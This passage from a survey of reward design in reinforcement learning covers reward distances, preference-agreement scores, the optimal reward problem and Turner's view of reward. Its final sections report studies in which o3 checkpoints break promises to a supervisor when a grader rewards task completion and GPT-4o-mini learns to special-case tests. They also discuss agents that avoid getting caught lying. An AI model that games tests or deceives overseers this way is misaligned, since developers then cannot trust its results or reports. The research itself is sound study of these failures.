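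One way to canonicalize uses a fixed policy $\pi$, which can simply pick actions at random, and its expected return $V^\pi$ from each state:

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big]$$

where *S′* is drawn from the states that action *a* can lead to. Skalse and colleagues call this Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL). In the three-state world, a random policy has an expected return of 2 from every state under the sparse reward. The move from start to goal becomes 3 − 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, the same as under EPIC. For rewards thought of as arrows, a STARC distance is essentially the angle between them once any part that affects all policies equally is gone.

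The main results are two bounds. Write $J_1$ and $J_2$ for expected return under the two rewards, and suppose that $R_2$ rates policy $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$. Then for every such pair of policies,

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\, d(R_1,R_2)$$

and for at least one such pair,

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \ge L\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\, d(R_1,R_2)$$

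where *U* and *L* are positive constants for the environment. The upper bound means that a small distance guarantees a small loss, and the lower bound means that a large distance always reflects a large possible loss. Any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors, so Skalse and colleagues don't expect anyone to improve on STARC by much.

These bounds cover all policies, including bad ones. In the three-state world with a wrong bonus of 2, the best policy loses nothing. But a policy that goes to the goal two-thirds of the time and to the start otherwise earns 4 under both rewards, while a policy that always goes to the middle earns 4 under the reward with the bonus and 0 under the sparse one. Switching from the first policy to the second loses 4 out of a possible 6 under the sparse reward, but changes nothing under the faulty one.

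### Why both papers can be right

Skalse and colleagues also prove that EPIC has no upper bound of this kind. This is compatible with Gleave and colleagues' theorem, because Gleave and colleagues measure the loss relative to the size of the reward function, $\lVert R_1\rVert_2$, while Skalse and colleagues measure it relative to the gap in return between the best and worst policies. The size can be huge when the gap is tiny, so a loss that is small relative to the size can still be large relative to the gap.

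Suppose two reward functions both give 1,000 for a move that the environment never allows, but one gives 1 for reaching the goal and the other gives -1. They are almost perfectly correlated, so their EPIC distance is close to zero, but they rank policies in opposite orders. The loss from optimizing the wrong one is small relative to 1,000, consistent with Gleave and colleagues' bound, but it is the entire range of reward the agent can actually get. Skalse and colleagues argue that a designer cares about the loss relative to that achievable range, which seems right for a fixed environment.

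The STARC paper also shows that EPIC gives no lower bound on regret, since the EPIC distance can be positive between rewards that rank all policies identically. Gleave and colleagues had already pointed out that no distance can give a lower bound in every environment, because if the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies earn the same and regret is always zero. STARC avoids this problem by measuring distance for one environment at a time.

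Gleave and colleagues compare two grid-world rewards, Path and Cliff, that have the same best policy when every move succeeds. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy under Cliff takes a detour to avoid falling. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, which is useful to a designer who doesn't know what environment the agent will act in. It matters less to one who is sure the agent won't slip.

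DARD depends on the environment, but it has no proven regret bound, and impossible moves can still affect it. Skalse and colleagues give an example with three states that the agent visits in a fixed cycle, whatever it does. Two reward functions give zero for every possible move and differ only on impossible ones. Every policy therefore gets zero reward under both, but the DARD distance between them is positive.

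### How well the distances track regret

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, each with 32 states and four actions. They measured how closely each distance correlated with the regret of the best policies:

| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC with VAL, squared differences | 0.856 |
| STARC with VAL, absolute differences | 0.873 |

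STARC performs better, though not by a huge margin. The normalization and comparison methods can matter more than the choice of canonical form. One variant that used EPIC's canonical form with different norms had a correlation of only 0.052.

The distances were less accurate in Reacher, a simulated robot arm with continuous movement, where Skalse and colleagues had to estimate them from samples. A shaped copy of the true reward should have been at distance 0 but came out at 0.90, on a scale where exact opposites are 2 apart. A random reward came out at 1.38 and the negated true reward at 1.71. The three rewards were in the right order, so the estimates could still rank candidates, but a designer couldn't have treated 0.90 as the actual distance. Nyanhongo and colleagues add that estimating the expected returns VAL needs takes repeated computation, which partly defeats the purpose of avoiding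 training.

### Comparing a reward with a person's ranking

All these distances need a second reward function for comparison. They therefore suit benchmarks where the true reward is known, as the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) still uses EPIC in this setting, to grade rewards from models that process images and text. A designer who already had the true reward written down would seldom need another reward function.

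Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, replace the true reward with a person's judgments. The person ranks some trajectories, or gambles over trajectories, and the reward function ranks the same ones by expected return. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}} = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

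*P* is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and *Q* is the number they rank in opposite ways. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only for the person. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Shaping can't change the score if the trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states.

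In their example, a car's reward function gives 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 9 − 5 = 4, so the reward function ranks the four options, from best to worst, as success, gamble, parked, crash. A person would probably rather stay parked than take the gamble. If so, the two rankings agree on the order of five of the six pairs of options and disagree on one, which gives a score of (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

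Raising the crash penalty to 90 makes the gamble worth 0, the same as staying parked. The score is then $5/\sqrt{6 \times 5}$, or about 0.91. Any penalty above 90 gives a perfect 1, whether it is 91 or a million, because a perfect score means only that the reward function matches the person's ranking of the options compared. These penalties could get different scores if the person also ranked gambles with a much smaller chance of a crash.

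Muslimani and colleagues tested the score with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, who chose between pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. A simulated expert ranked 12 trajectories by the task measure. Without the score, participants picked the reward that trained better policies 65% of the time. With it, they did so 93% of the time, and 95% when they also saw a chart of the two rankings. Their average rating of mental workload, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 without the score to 1.96 with it and 1.83 with both the score and the chart. The study didn't count the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

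In a follow-up with a harder task, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to tune eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. Everyone could see the returns their weights gave to the trajectories in each pair, and six people also saw the score. Policies trained on those six people's final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. Reported workload was 30% lower with the score. The groups were small, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Tuning also remained slow, as participants adjusted their weights an average of 44 times with the score and 50 times without it.

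The follow-up therefore also trains reward models to maximize a smooth version of the score directly:

$$\tilde\sigma_{\text{TAC}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,y \tanh\big(\alpha\,(G(\tau_1) - G(\tau_2))\big)\big]$$

Here *y* is 1 if the person prefers trajectory $\tau_1$ and −1 if they prefer $\tau_2$, *G* is the return, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the score responds to differences in return. Because tanh levels off, a preference that the model gets badly wrong has little influence on training. In Gran Turismo 7, agents trained on the resulting reward averaged 270.7 seconds a lap, compared with 277.7 for agents trained with the standard method of learning from preferences. In Lunar Lander, the two methods didn't differ significantly.

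### No term for the learner

The formulas for these distances and scores concern the best policies, or the ranking of policies or trajectories. They don't include the learning algorithm, so they can't be used to predict which policy a training run will find. For example, the sparse and shaped rewards in the three-state world are at distance 0. But, as in Murphy's corridor, a Q-learning agent learns nothing from the sparse reward until it first reaches the goal, whereas the shaped reward gives it 1 for its first move from start to middle.

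Wulfe and colleagues' own results show the same gap between a reward's distance from the true reward and the return its policies earn. In the bouncing-balls game, policies trained on the true reward earned an average return of 9.6, while policies trained on a shaped copy, also at DARD distance 0, earned 12.0. Policies trained on a reward learned from preferences earned 10.8, more than those trained on the true reward, even though the learned reward was at distance 0.11.

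In PointMaze, the two rewards that were far from the true one by EPIC distance came from a method that trains a policy and a reward together. The policies trained alongside those rewards earned −5.4 and −5.1, about as much as a policy trained on the true reward, but new policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards earned −27 and −31.

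## The case for choosing the reward that produces the best policy

The policy standard takes the learner into account, unlike the reward distances. Its defenders treat the learner's limits as given and look for the reward that leads that learner to behave best.

### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto took evolution as their model in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). Natural selection favors animals that reproduce, but the things animals find rewarding, such as food, sex and play, only tend to lead to reproduction, sometimes quite indirectly. Singh, Lewis and colleagues cite experiments in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010) in which hungry rats explored unfamiliar spaces instead of eating, and monkeys pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Children explore soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploring leads to food. Evolution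 probably made exploring rewarding in itself because exploring helped animals in many different environments.

The optimal reward problem treats the designer as evolution and the reward function as something to select:

$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E\sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\langle A(r),E\rangle}\,[F(h)]$$

- *A* is the learner.
- $\mathcal{R}_A$ is the set of candidate reward functions.
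- *E* is an environment, drawn at random from the distribution *P* of environments in which the designer wants the agent to do well.
- *h* is the history of everything the agent observes and does over its lifetime in *E*, while it learns from the reward *r*.
- *F* is the fitness function, which gives each history a score. It plays the part of the task measure.

The best reward is the one with the highest average fitness. Because the history *h* covers the agent's whole lifetime, mistakes made while learning count too. So a reward that leads slowly to an excellent policy can score lower than one that leads quickly to a decent policy. The fitness function *F* can be any function of the history, so it can measure success at a task like "always move in the same direction", even on a grid where no Markov reward expresses that task.

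The fitness-based reward gives the agent reward equal to the fitness it gains at each step. If the candidates include this reward, the best candidate can't do worse than it, by definition. Experiments are needed to measure how much better the best candidate can do.

### Hungry Thirsty

In Hungry Thirsty, a thirsty agent can't eat, and only steps without hunger count. The world is a 6 × 6 grid, and walls with gaps divide it into four rooms. The food and water are in corners that vary between lifetimes but stay fixed within each one. Eating ends the agent's hunger for one step. Drinking ends its thirst, which then returns with a probability of 0.1 on each step.

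Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions on a Q-learning agent with a lifetime of 75,000 steps. Each reward function assigned a value between −1 and 1 to each combination of hunger and thirst. They tried several learning rates and amounts of random exploration with each reward and kept the best result, so a reward was unlikely to rank low just because one setting didn't suit it. The best-performing reward was the one already quoted, which gave the agent −0.05 when it was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when only hungry, 1.0 when only thirsty and 0.5 when neither.

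The most obvious reward, a positive number for not being hungry and 0 otherwise, did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suspect it led to too little exploration. The agent's value estimates start near 0. If an ordinary step gives a small negative reward, the estimates for actions the agent has tried fall below 0, so untried actions look better. With a reward of 0, this doesn't happen. A small penalty for hunger fixed that problem, but even the best reward based on hunger alone did worse than many that also depended on thirst.

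The agent is hungry most of the time, so the two values that the winning reward assigns to hungry states matter most. A hungry agent receives 0.04 less per step when it is also thirsty. Thirst takes about ten steps to return on average, so a drink adds about 0.4 to a hungry agent's total reward, slightly less than the 0.51 it gains from one step without hunger or thirst. Drinking therefore increases the agent's reward immediately, and the agent doesn't have to wait for Q-learning to pass the value of food back through every square between the food and the water.

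Fitness peaked at a thirst penalty of 0.04. All the rewards that beat the best hunger-only reward had a positive thirst penalty, but only a narrow range of penalties worked this well. Some other rewards kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time than the winner did, and made this so rewarding that the agent didn't eat often enough. A designer who correctly guessed that thirst should carry a penalty could still easily have picked a bad number. (Booth and colleagues later used this world to test whether people fit rewards too closely to one learner.)

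### Boxes

In their other experiment, Singh and colleagues replaced the food and water with two boxes in randomly chosen corners. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half open for one step, and the agent must eat on that step or the food escapes. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 on each step. Each meal adds 1 to fitness. They searched 54,000 reward functions based on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes.

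In one version, food was available throughout a lifetime of 10,000 steps. In the other, lifetimes lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000, so nothing the agent did in that time could raise its fitness. The best rewards for this second version were:

| State | Best reward | Best reward based on hunger alone |
|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
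| Hungry, one box half open | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, no box half open | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Under the hunger-only reward, every step of the first half earned −0.01 whatever the agent did, so the agent could not learn from its rewards that boxes were worth opening. Under the best reward, opening an empty box raised the agent's reward by 0.04 for one step, so it learned where the boxes were and how to open them. When food appeared, it immediately began eating at a nearly constant rate, while the hunger-only agent was still learning that boxes contained food.

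The best reward also led to a better way of eating. The hunger-only agent mostly waited beside one box for it to close, which takes ten steps on average. The agent with the best reward ran back and forth between the two boxes, a trip that takes fewer than ten steps on average, and ate from both. As with thirst, some rewards took this too far, producing agents that kept both boxes open even more of the time but didn't stop to eat.

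Potential-based shaping might not have worked here. Singh and colleagues point out that its influence fades as the agent learns, so the agent could have stopped opening boxes before the food arrived.

### Limited agents

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, explain these results by the agent's limits. Real agents have limited time, memory and computing power, and often make false assumptions about their environment. An agent without such limits would find the best policy from the designer's own reward, so no other reward could produce a better one. In economics, Samuelson and Swinkels made a similar argument about evolution. They argued that a person who fully understood the world would leave the most descendants by caring only about leaving descendants, but that people with less understanding leave more if evolution also makes them care about eating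 and sex.

Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, puts the argument as a comparison of agents. Write $R_O$ for the designer's own reward, which grades every agent, and $U(R,\theta)$ for the expected return, measured in $R_O$, of an agent with design $\theta$ that learns from the reward *R*. Let $\Theta$ be the set of designs the designer can afford to run, and $\bar\Theta$ the set of all possible designs. Then

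$$\max_{\theta\in\Theta} U(R_O,\theta)\;\le\;\max_{R,\;\theta\in\Theta} U(R,\theta)\;\le\;\max_{\theta\in\bar\Theta} U(R_O,\theta)$$

The left inequality holds because the designer can choose any *R*, including $R_O$. The right one holds because an unlimited agent already earns as much of $R_O$ as any agent can. A better reward can therefore recover at most the $R_O$ that the agent loses because of its limits, and it brings no improvement if the agent loses none.

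Sorg and colleagues tested this with a simulated bird in a 3 × 3 grid divided into three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer's reward is 1 for eating a worm and 0 otherwise. The bird can see the worm and plans a fixed number of steps ahead, using a model of the grid that it learns from experience. If the worm is more steps away than the bird plans ahead, all its actions look equally good and it moves at random.

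The candidate rewards added a bonus for actions the bird hadn't taken recently:

$$R = \beta_E\,\phi_E + \beta_c\left(1-\frac{1}{c}\right)$$

Here $\phi_E$ is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. The term in brackets is 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten. Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights $\beta_E$ and $\beta_c$ at each planning depth from 0 to 9.

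At depth 0 the bird didn't plan, so the reward made no difference. At depths between 0 and 8 the bonus helped a great deal, because it made the bird search the corridors systematically. In some cases, the better reward helped at least as much as planning two steps further ahead. At depth 8 or more the bird could always plan a route to the worm. Its planning was no longer limited, so the designer's own reward was as good as any other, as the argument implies.

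In a second experiment, the bird could plan ahead without limit, but it could see the worm only when standing on it and could not remember where it had already looked.

| Agent | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Designer's reward | 0.0086 |
| Random actions | 6.0 |
| Best reward found | 74.5 |
| Agent that tracks where it has looked | 115.3 |

With the designer's reward, the bird did far worse than if it had moved at random. Its model predicted worms where it had found them before, so it kept trying the same spot, even though no new worm could appear there until it had eaten one elsewhere. The bird never took a random action, which could have moved it away from that spot, so this result makes the designer's reward look worse than it needs to. Random movement is a fairer baseline, and the best reward still did about 12 times better.

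The best weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for doing something the agent hadn't done recently. By the fidelity standard, this is a strange reward for a designer who cares only about worms, because one unfamiliar action can earn the agent more than six times as much as eating a worm.

### A reward that penalizes what the designer wants

Time can also limit what an agent learns. In Sorg's Fish-or-Bait world, a Q-learning agent can eat worms in one corner of a grid or use them as bait to catch fish in another. The designer values a worm at 0.04 and a fish at 1. Eating worms is easy to learn, because the agent only has to find them and stay there. To eat a fish, it must carry a worm across the grid without eating it, which takes about 12,000 steps to learn. Sorg searched for the best reward at lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps.

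For lifetimes of up to 12,000 steps, the best reward function gave a small positive reward for worms and zero for fish. Between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the agent could learn to fish but wouldn't have enough time left to benefit from it. The best reward function then gave a large positive reward for worms and heavily penalized fish, the reverse of what the designer prefers. From 26,000 steps on, it gave a large positive reward for fish and penalized worms, which kept the agent from eating its bait.

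Sorg compared these with the designer's own reward plus the best constant added at every step. Agents given that reward fished only if their lifetimes were about 40,000 steps or longer. For the longest lifetimes, agents given the best reward scored about 450 higher on the designer's measure, equivalent to 450 extra fish. For lifetimes of 25,000 steps or less, their advantage was consistent but small.

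Knox and colleagues' complaint about tuning a reward to one training length applies here. An agent trained on the best reward for 25,000 steps settles into eating worms. If it runs longer, it falls behind an agent trained on the best reward for 26,000 steps. A designer who doesn't know how long the agent will run can't tell which of these nearly opposite rewards to use.

### Weak and strong mitigation

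All these results leave out the computation needed to find the reward. In Hungry Thirsty, running the agent for one lifetime on each of the 3,240 candidates takes 243 million steps, and Singh and colleagues averaged over many lifetimes. The designer might have done better to give that computation to the agent.

Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, therefore distinguish two claims. A reward weakly mitigates an agent's limits if the agent does better with it than with the designer's reward, no matter how expensive the reward was to find. This is what the earlier experiments had shown. Strong mitigation also counts the cost of the search. Suppose that a designer can afford $\tau$ milliseconds of computation per decision, and that *C* is a program that searches for rewards while the agent runs. *C* strongly mitigates the agent's limits if

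$$\max_{\theta:\;\text{cost}(C,\theta)\le\tau} U(C,\theta)\;>\;\max_{\theta:\;\text{cost}(\theta)\le\tau} U(R_O,\theta)$$

where $U(C,\theta)$ is the agent's expected return, again measured in $R_O$, when *C* chooses its rewards. Both sides have the same budget, but on the left some of it goes to *C*, so the agent itself may have to plan less.

Bratman and colleagues tried several versions of *C*. Some treated each reward function as an option to try for a while and keep if the agent did well. Another adjusted the reward's weights a little at a time, using a method from *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010). In a small foraging world, searching for a reward was worthwhile if each decision had to take less than about 0.22 milliseconds. With more time, planning further ahead with the designer's reward worked better, and an agent that planned 11 steps ahead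 acted optimally.

That comparison wasn't quite fair, because the candidate rewards included the distance to the food, a hint that the ordinary agent's reward lacked. But in a larger world, Bratman and colleagues replaced this hint with a measure of the agent's own prediction errors, and the search was still worthwhile below about 8 milliseconds per decision.

They also tested the method on the board game Othello, where the reward put a learned weight on each square. At the largest setting, the agent with reward search needed nearly twice as long per move as the same agent without it, but it still scored better than ordinary agents that used the same time per move. The opponent was the same fixed program throughout, so some of the gain may have come from adapting to it.

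The search didn't always work. In a simulated taxi game, a version that learned which reward to use in each situation did well when the agent had a correct model of the game, but poorly when the agent had to learn the model itself. Bratman and colleagues suggest that the search went wrong because the agent's behavior was changing.

Later researchers have automated the search for rewards in other ways. The method in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) updates the reward as the policy changes. In a worked example, the reward at first penalizes only the worst action in a state. Once the policy no longer takes that action, the reward penalizes the second worst as well.

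### Improving the agent instead

If the agent's limits are at fault, the designer could improve the agent and leave the reward alone. The bird that couldn't see the worm was helped more by a memory of where it had looked than by the best reward. Knox and colleagues treat the reward as part of the problem and the learner as part of the solution, which favors adding the memory.

Sorg accepts part of this objection. The best program a given computer can run does at least as well as the best program that works by maximizing some reward, because the designer has more programs to choose from. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian had studied how to design the best program directly. They found provably best designs for very simple agents, but expected that finding them would be difficult with a larger set of possible programs.

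Sorg's reply is partly practical. Memory takes computation, and a designer who doesn't have enough for it may still be able to improve the reward. In some cases, changing the reward also helps more than adjusting the agent. Sorg and colleagues trained a Q-learning agent on Acrobot, where a two-part arm has to swing its tip above a line as quickly as possible. Rewarding the height of the tip, with a small penalty per step, helped at every resolution of the agent's value estimates except the coarsest. From many starting points, this change helped more than choosing a better resolution.

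A good reward may also carry over to other environments, because the agent still works out how to earn it. Sorg and colleagues put the bird in a grid with a dark room, where it couldn't tell two squares apart, so it kept mispredicting its own movements. The best reward penalized it for going where its predictions had been poor, which made it take the long way around. They then used the same reward in a grid where a fan blew the bird away from the worm. The bird's model also handled the fan badly, but with this reward the bird ate 78.2 worms per 1,000 steps, compared with 80.6 for a reward tuned to that grid and 33.5 for the designer's own. Two small grids aren't much evidence, but a reward that compensates for a flaw in the agent could plausibly help wherever that flaw matters.

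Sorg also argues that choosing a reward doesn't restrict which policies the designer can get. For any policy $\pi$, the reward

$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a=\pi(s)\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

makes an agent that plans even one step ahead follow $\pi$ exactly. A reward function can therefore specify a goal, step-by-step instructions or anything in between. This is less help to the policy standard than it may seem. A designer who could write down $R_\pi$ would already know the policy and wouldn't need to train anything. The work of choosing actions would also have moved from the agent into the reward function, and Sorg leaves the cost of computing rewards to future research.

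Sorg also assumes that designers know their own preferences. A designer might reward a self-driving car for arriving and penalize it for crashing, and only later discover that it drives on the shoulder. Solving the optimal reward problem wouldn't prevent this, because the search selects for high scores under *F*. The designer still has to state what they want in *F*, the function used to grade the agent's behavior, rather than in the reward the agent learns from.

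## The view that rewards shape dispositions and state no goal

The fidelity standard is that a reward function should match the designer's utility. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, thinks this standard rests on a mistake about what reward is. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argued that a utility function describes how good outcomes are, while a reward function changes a network during training by strengthening whatever computation led to the rewarded action. He compares reward to a chisel, which shapes a statue and doesn't need to resemble it.

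### What an update strengthens

In the REINFORCE update, the reward appears only in the advantage. The rest of the update, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)$, depends on the network's current parameters. Two networks that choose the same action through different internal computations can therefore receive the same reward and change in different ways.

Turner describes a person who presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The robot's network is probably processing the trash, the can and the position of its arm at that moment, so the update strengthens the computations that recognize trash and move it. The network isn't computing anything about the button, so the update can't strengthen computations about it. The robot may later learn that the button changes its network. But pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of clearing trash, so a robot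 that plans for clean rooms has a reason not to press it.

Turner predicts that trained agents won't mainly pursue reward for its own sake. Turner also makes the conceptual claim that a reward function doesn't express how good anything is, so it doesn't describe the agent's goal or the designer's.

Turner limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE, which don't plan with a model of the environment. The forecast may fail for an agent that searches for high-reward plans as it runs. Sorg and colleagues' bird, for instance, used its reward function to choose each move, so reward was its goal. He expects the conceptual claim to hold for any algorithm that uses reward to compute small updates.

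Turner points out that a real robot would soon destroy itself if it explored as thoroughly as the guarantee for Q-learning requires, so the guarantee does not refute the forecast. People can also leave a strong reward untried, for example by avoiding an addictive drug all their lives.

### What becomes of correctness

Turner advises designers to stop looking for a reward that would be safe to maximize, and to ask what kind of agent a reward will produce. If he is right, the strongest argument for a faithful reward is much weaker, because it is about agents that powerfully optimize the return. The theorems in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* would also apply to fewer systems. But bad rewards would still do harm. If a car earns reward for crashing, training strengthens whatever made it crash, whether or not the car ever pursues reward.

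The policy standard is closer to Turner's view, since both judge a reward by what training produces. But the policy standard measures performance, whereas Turner is concerned with what the agent has come to value, and two policies with the same score can differ in that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a post from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, describes a well-known example in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right rather than to seek the coin. On those levels the reward looks sound by the policy standard, but on Turner's view training had already built the wrong disposition before anyone moved the coin.

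Turner's view is harder to apply than the policy standard. The policy standard gives the designer a score for comparing rewards, and the optimal reward problem is to search for the reward that scores highest. Turner offers no comparable score for dispositions.

Some dispositions may also be impossible to separate by rewarding behavior. According to *Reward Function Design*, an online essay on how rewards shape an AI's motives, a learner cannot distinguish a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught lying. The essay predicts that a capable agent will learn to avoid getting caught, because undetected lies go unpunished and may even earn reward. It suggests studying rewards that depend partly on activity inside the network, and argues that human social drives work this way.

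### Does training select for reward-seekers?

Turner argues that although training selects policies with high reward, it needn't produce policies that aim for high reward, because it favors anything else that accompanies reward just as strongly. If the agent earns reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Turner also uses the example of evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their main aim. Singh and colleagues had used evolution for a different purpose, as a model for choosing rewards.

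This view refutes the claim that reward-seeking follows from the definition of reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that reward-seeking is unlikely. An agent trained on many tasks might do well by learning the general strategy of finding out what earns reward and doing it, instead of learning a separate disposition for each task. Turner considered this possibility in 2022 but thought training would strengthen the rewarded activities just as much.

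*Reward Function Design* gives another reason to doubt this view, mainly for a hypothetical future AI that plans with learned value estimates. Training keeps moving those estimates closer to the reward, so the agent's motives may come to match the reward too closely, including its errors. If human feedback counts as reward, the agent might force people to give good feedback. Stopping these updates early could help, but the agent's motives would then depend more on accidents of training.

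Turner has since given up one of his arguments. He had assumed that an agent has no thoughts about reward early in training, so training has none to strengthen. But language models have already been trained on text about rewards and AI training before reinforcement learning starts. In 2025 he acknowledged that he had overlooked this and said he now considered reward-seeking more likely. He still predicts that ordinary training won't by itself produce what he calls a reward optimizer, an agent that would reliably choose reward over finishing the task if it could have only one.

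He also doesn't accept reward hacking as proof that models want reward. A model that writes the expected test results into its code has found an unintended way to pass, but it could have learned this as a habit, without wanting reward. The OpenAI and Apollo post makes the same distinction with the example of a model that might always mark difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about how its work is graded.

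### A model that follows its grader

Testing whether a model acts on what it thinks will earn reward requires changing that belief and observing how the model behaves. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this with checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, an automated grader rewards finishing the task, while company leaders prefer honesty. The other copy's documents swap these preferences.

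Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that the task required.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents gave the company leaders the opposite preference each time, so a model that followed the leaders would have shown the reverse pattern. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to use for-loops. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader rose during training, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and company leaders, the results changed comparatively little.

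These results count against Turner's forecast, at least in its 2022 form. They don't show that o3 became a reward optimizer in his sense, because breaking the promise also completed the task. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking more broadly, as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, and they include models that seek the grader's approval only as a means to something else. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that a model might seek to have its individual actions reinforced, or to be deployed, rather than to get reward.

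One example from Højmark and colleagues comes closer to Turner's definition. A user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata indicated that a grader would reward even ones, and the model answered 4. They picked this example by hand, so it doesn't show how often models behave this way.

The results fit Turner's account of the mechanism better than they fit his forecast. If a model already has ideas about graders, and acting on those ideas earns reward, then training should strengthen them. But the more a model tracks its grader, the more the fidelity standard matters again, because the model may look for gaps between what the grader rewards and what the designer wants. Even a perfect grader might not be enough, since a model that behaves well to please the grader could behave differently when it isn't being graded.

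### Correct labels, more hacking

If reward strengthens the computation behind an action, then rewarding only good actions could still strengthen a bad way of reaching them. Turner and two colleagues tested this in an experiment with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave it coding problems along with test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass every test, the model had to write a special case into its code that returned the wrong answer for that input. The researchers counted any such special case as a hack. They then took three steps:

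1. Generate ten answers to each problem, under an instruction to pass the tests even if that took special-casing, with a warning that the model would otherwise get no reward. Under this instruction, 28% of answers were hacks.
2. Remove the hacks, using another language model as the judge, and keep one honest answer at random for each problem that had any. The researchers also checked answers by hand and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. The final training set had 146 answers.
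3. Fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on these answers with the instruction deleted, so that the model appeared to have written them without any encouragement to hack.

The fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. Fine-tuning on the same sort of honest answers with the instruction to hack left in place made hacking rarer. Deleting the instruction raised hacking nearly as much as ordinary fine-tuning on answers that were all hacks. One commenter called this comparison misleading because the ordinary fine-tuning kept the instruction and so partly taught the model to hack when told to.

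The likely cause is the reasoning the model wrote before each answer. Azarbal and colleagues found that 50% of the reasoning traces in the training set mentioned test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. One trace discussed working around the incorrect tests, but the model then wrote a correct function anyway. Most traces looked more innocent, and of ten chosen at random, the researchers called two suspicious and one borderline. With the instruction removed, fine-tuning taught the model to reason about passing tests unprompted, and on new problems that reasoning more often led to a hack.

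Another possible cause is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though they don't seem to express it. This works best between copies of the same model, so Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked a lot. For every model, though, deleting the instruction led to more hacking than leaving it in. Subliminal learning can't easily explain all of these results, although it may have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini.

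Several commenters asked for a version that trains on the code without the reasoning, which would test the explanation more directly. Another suggested that removing hacks leaves mostly problems where hacking is unnatural, so the answers can get about as close to hacking as talking about passing tests. Choosing from ten answers per problem reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. The researchers confirmed the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it.

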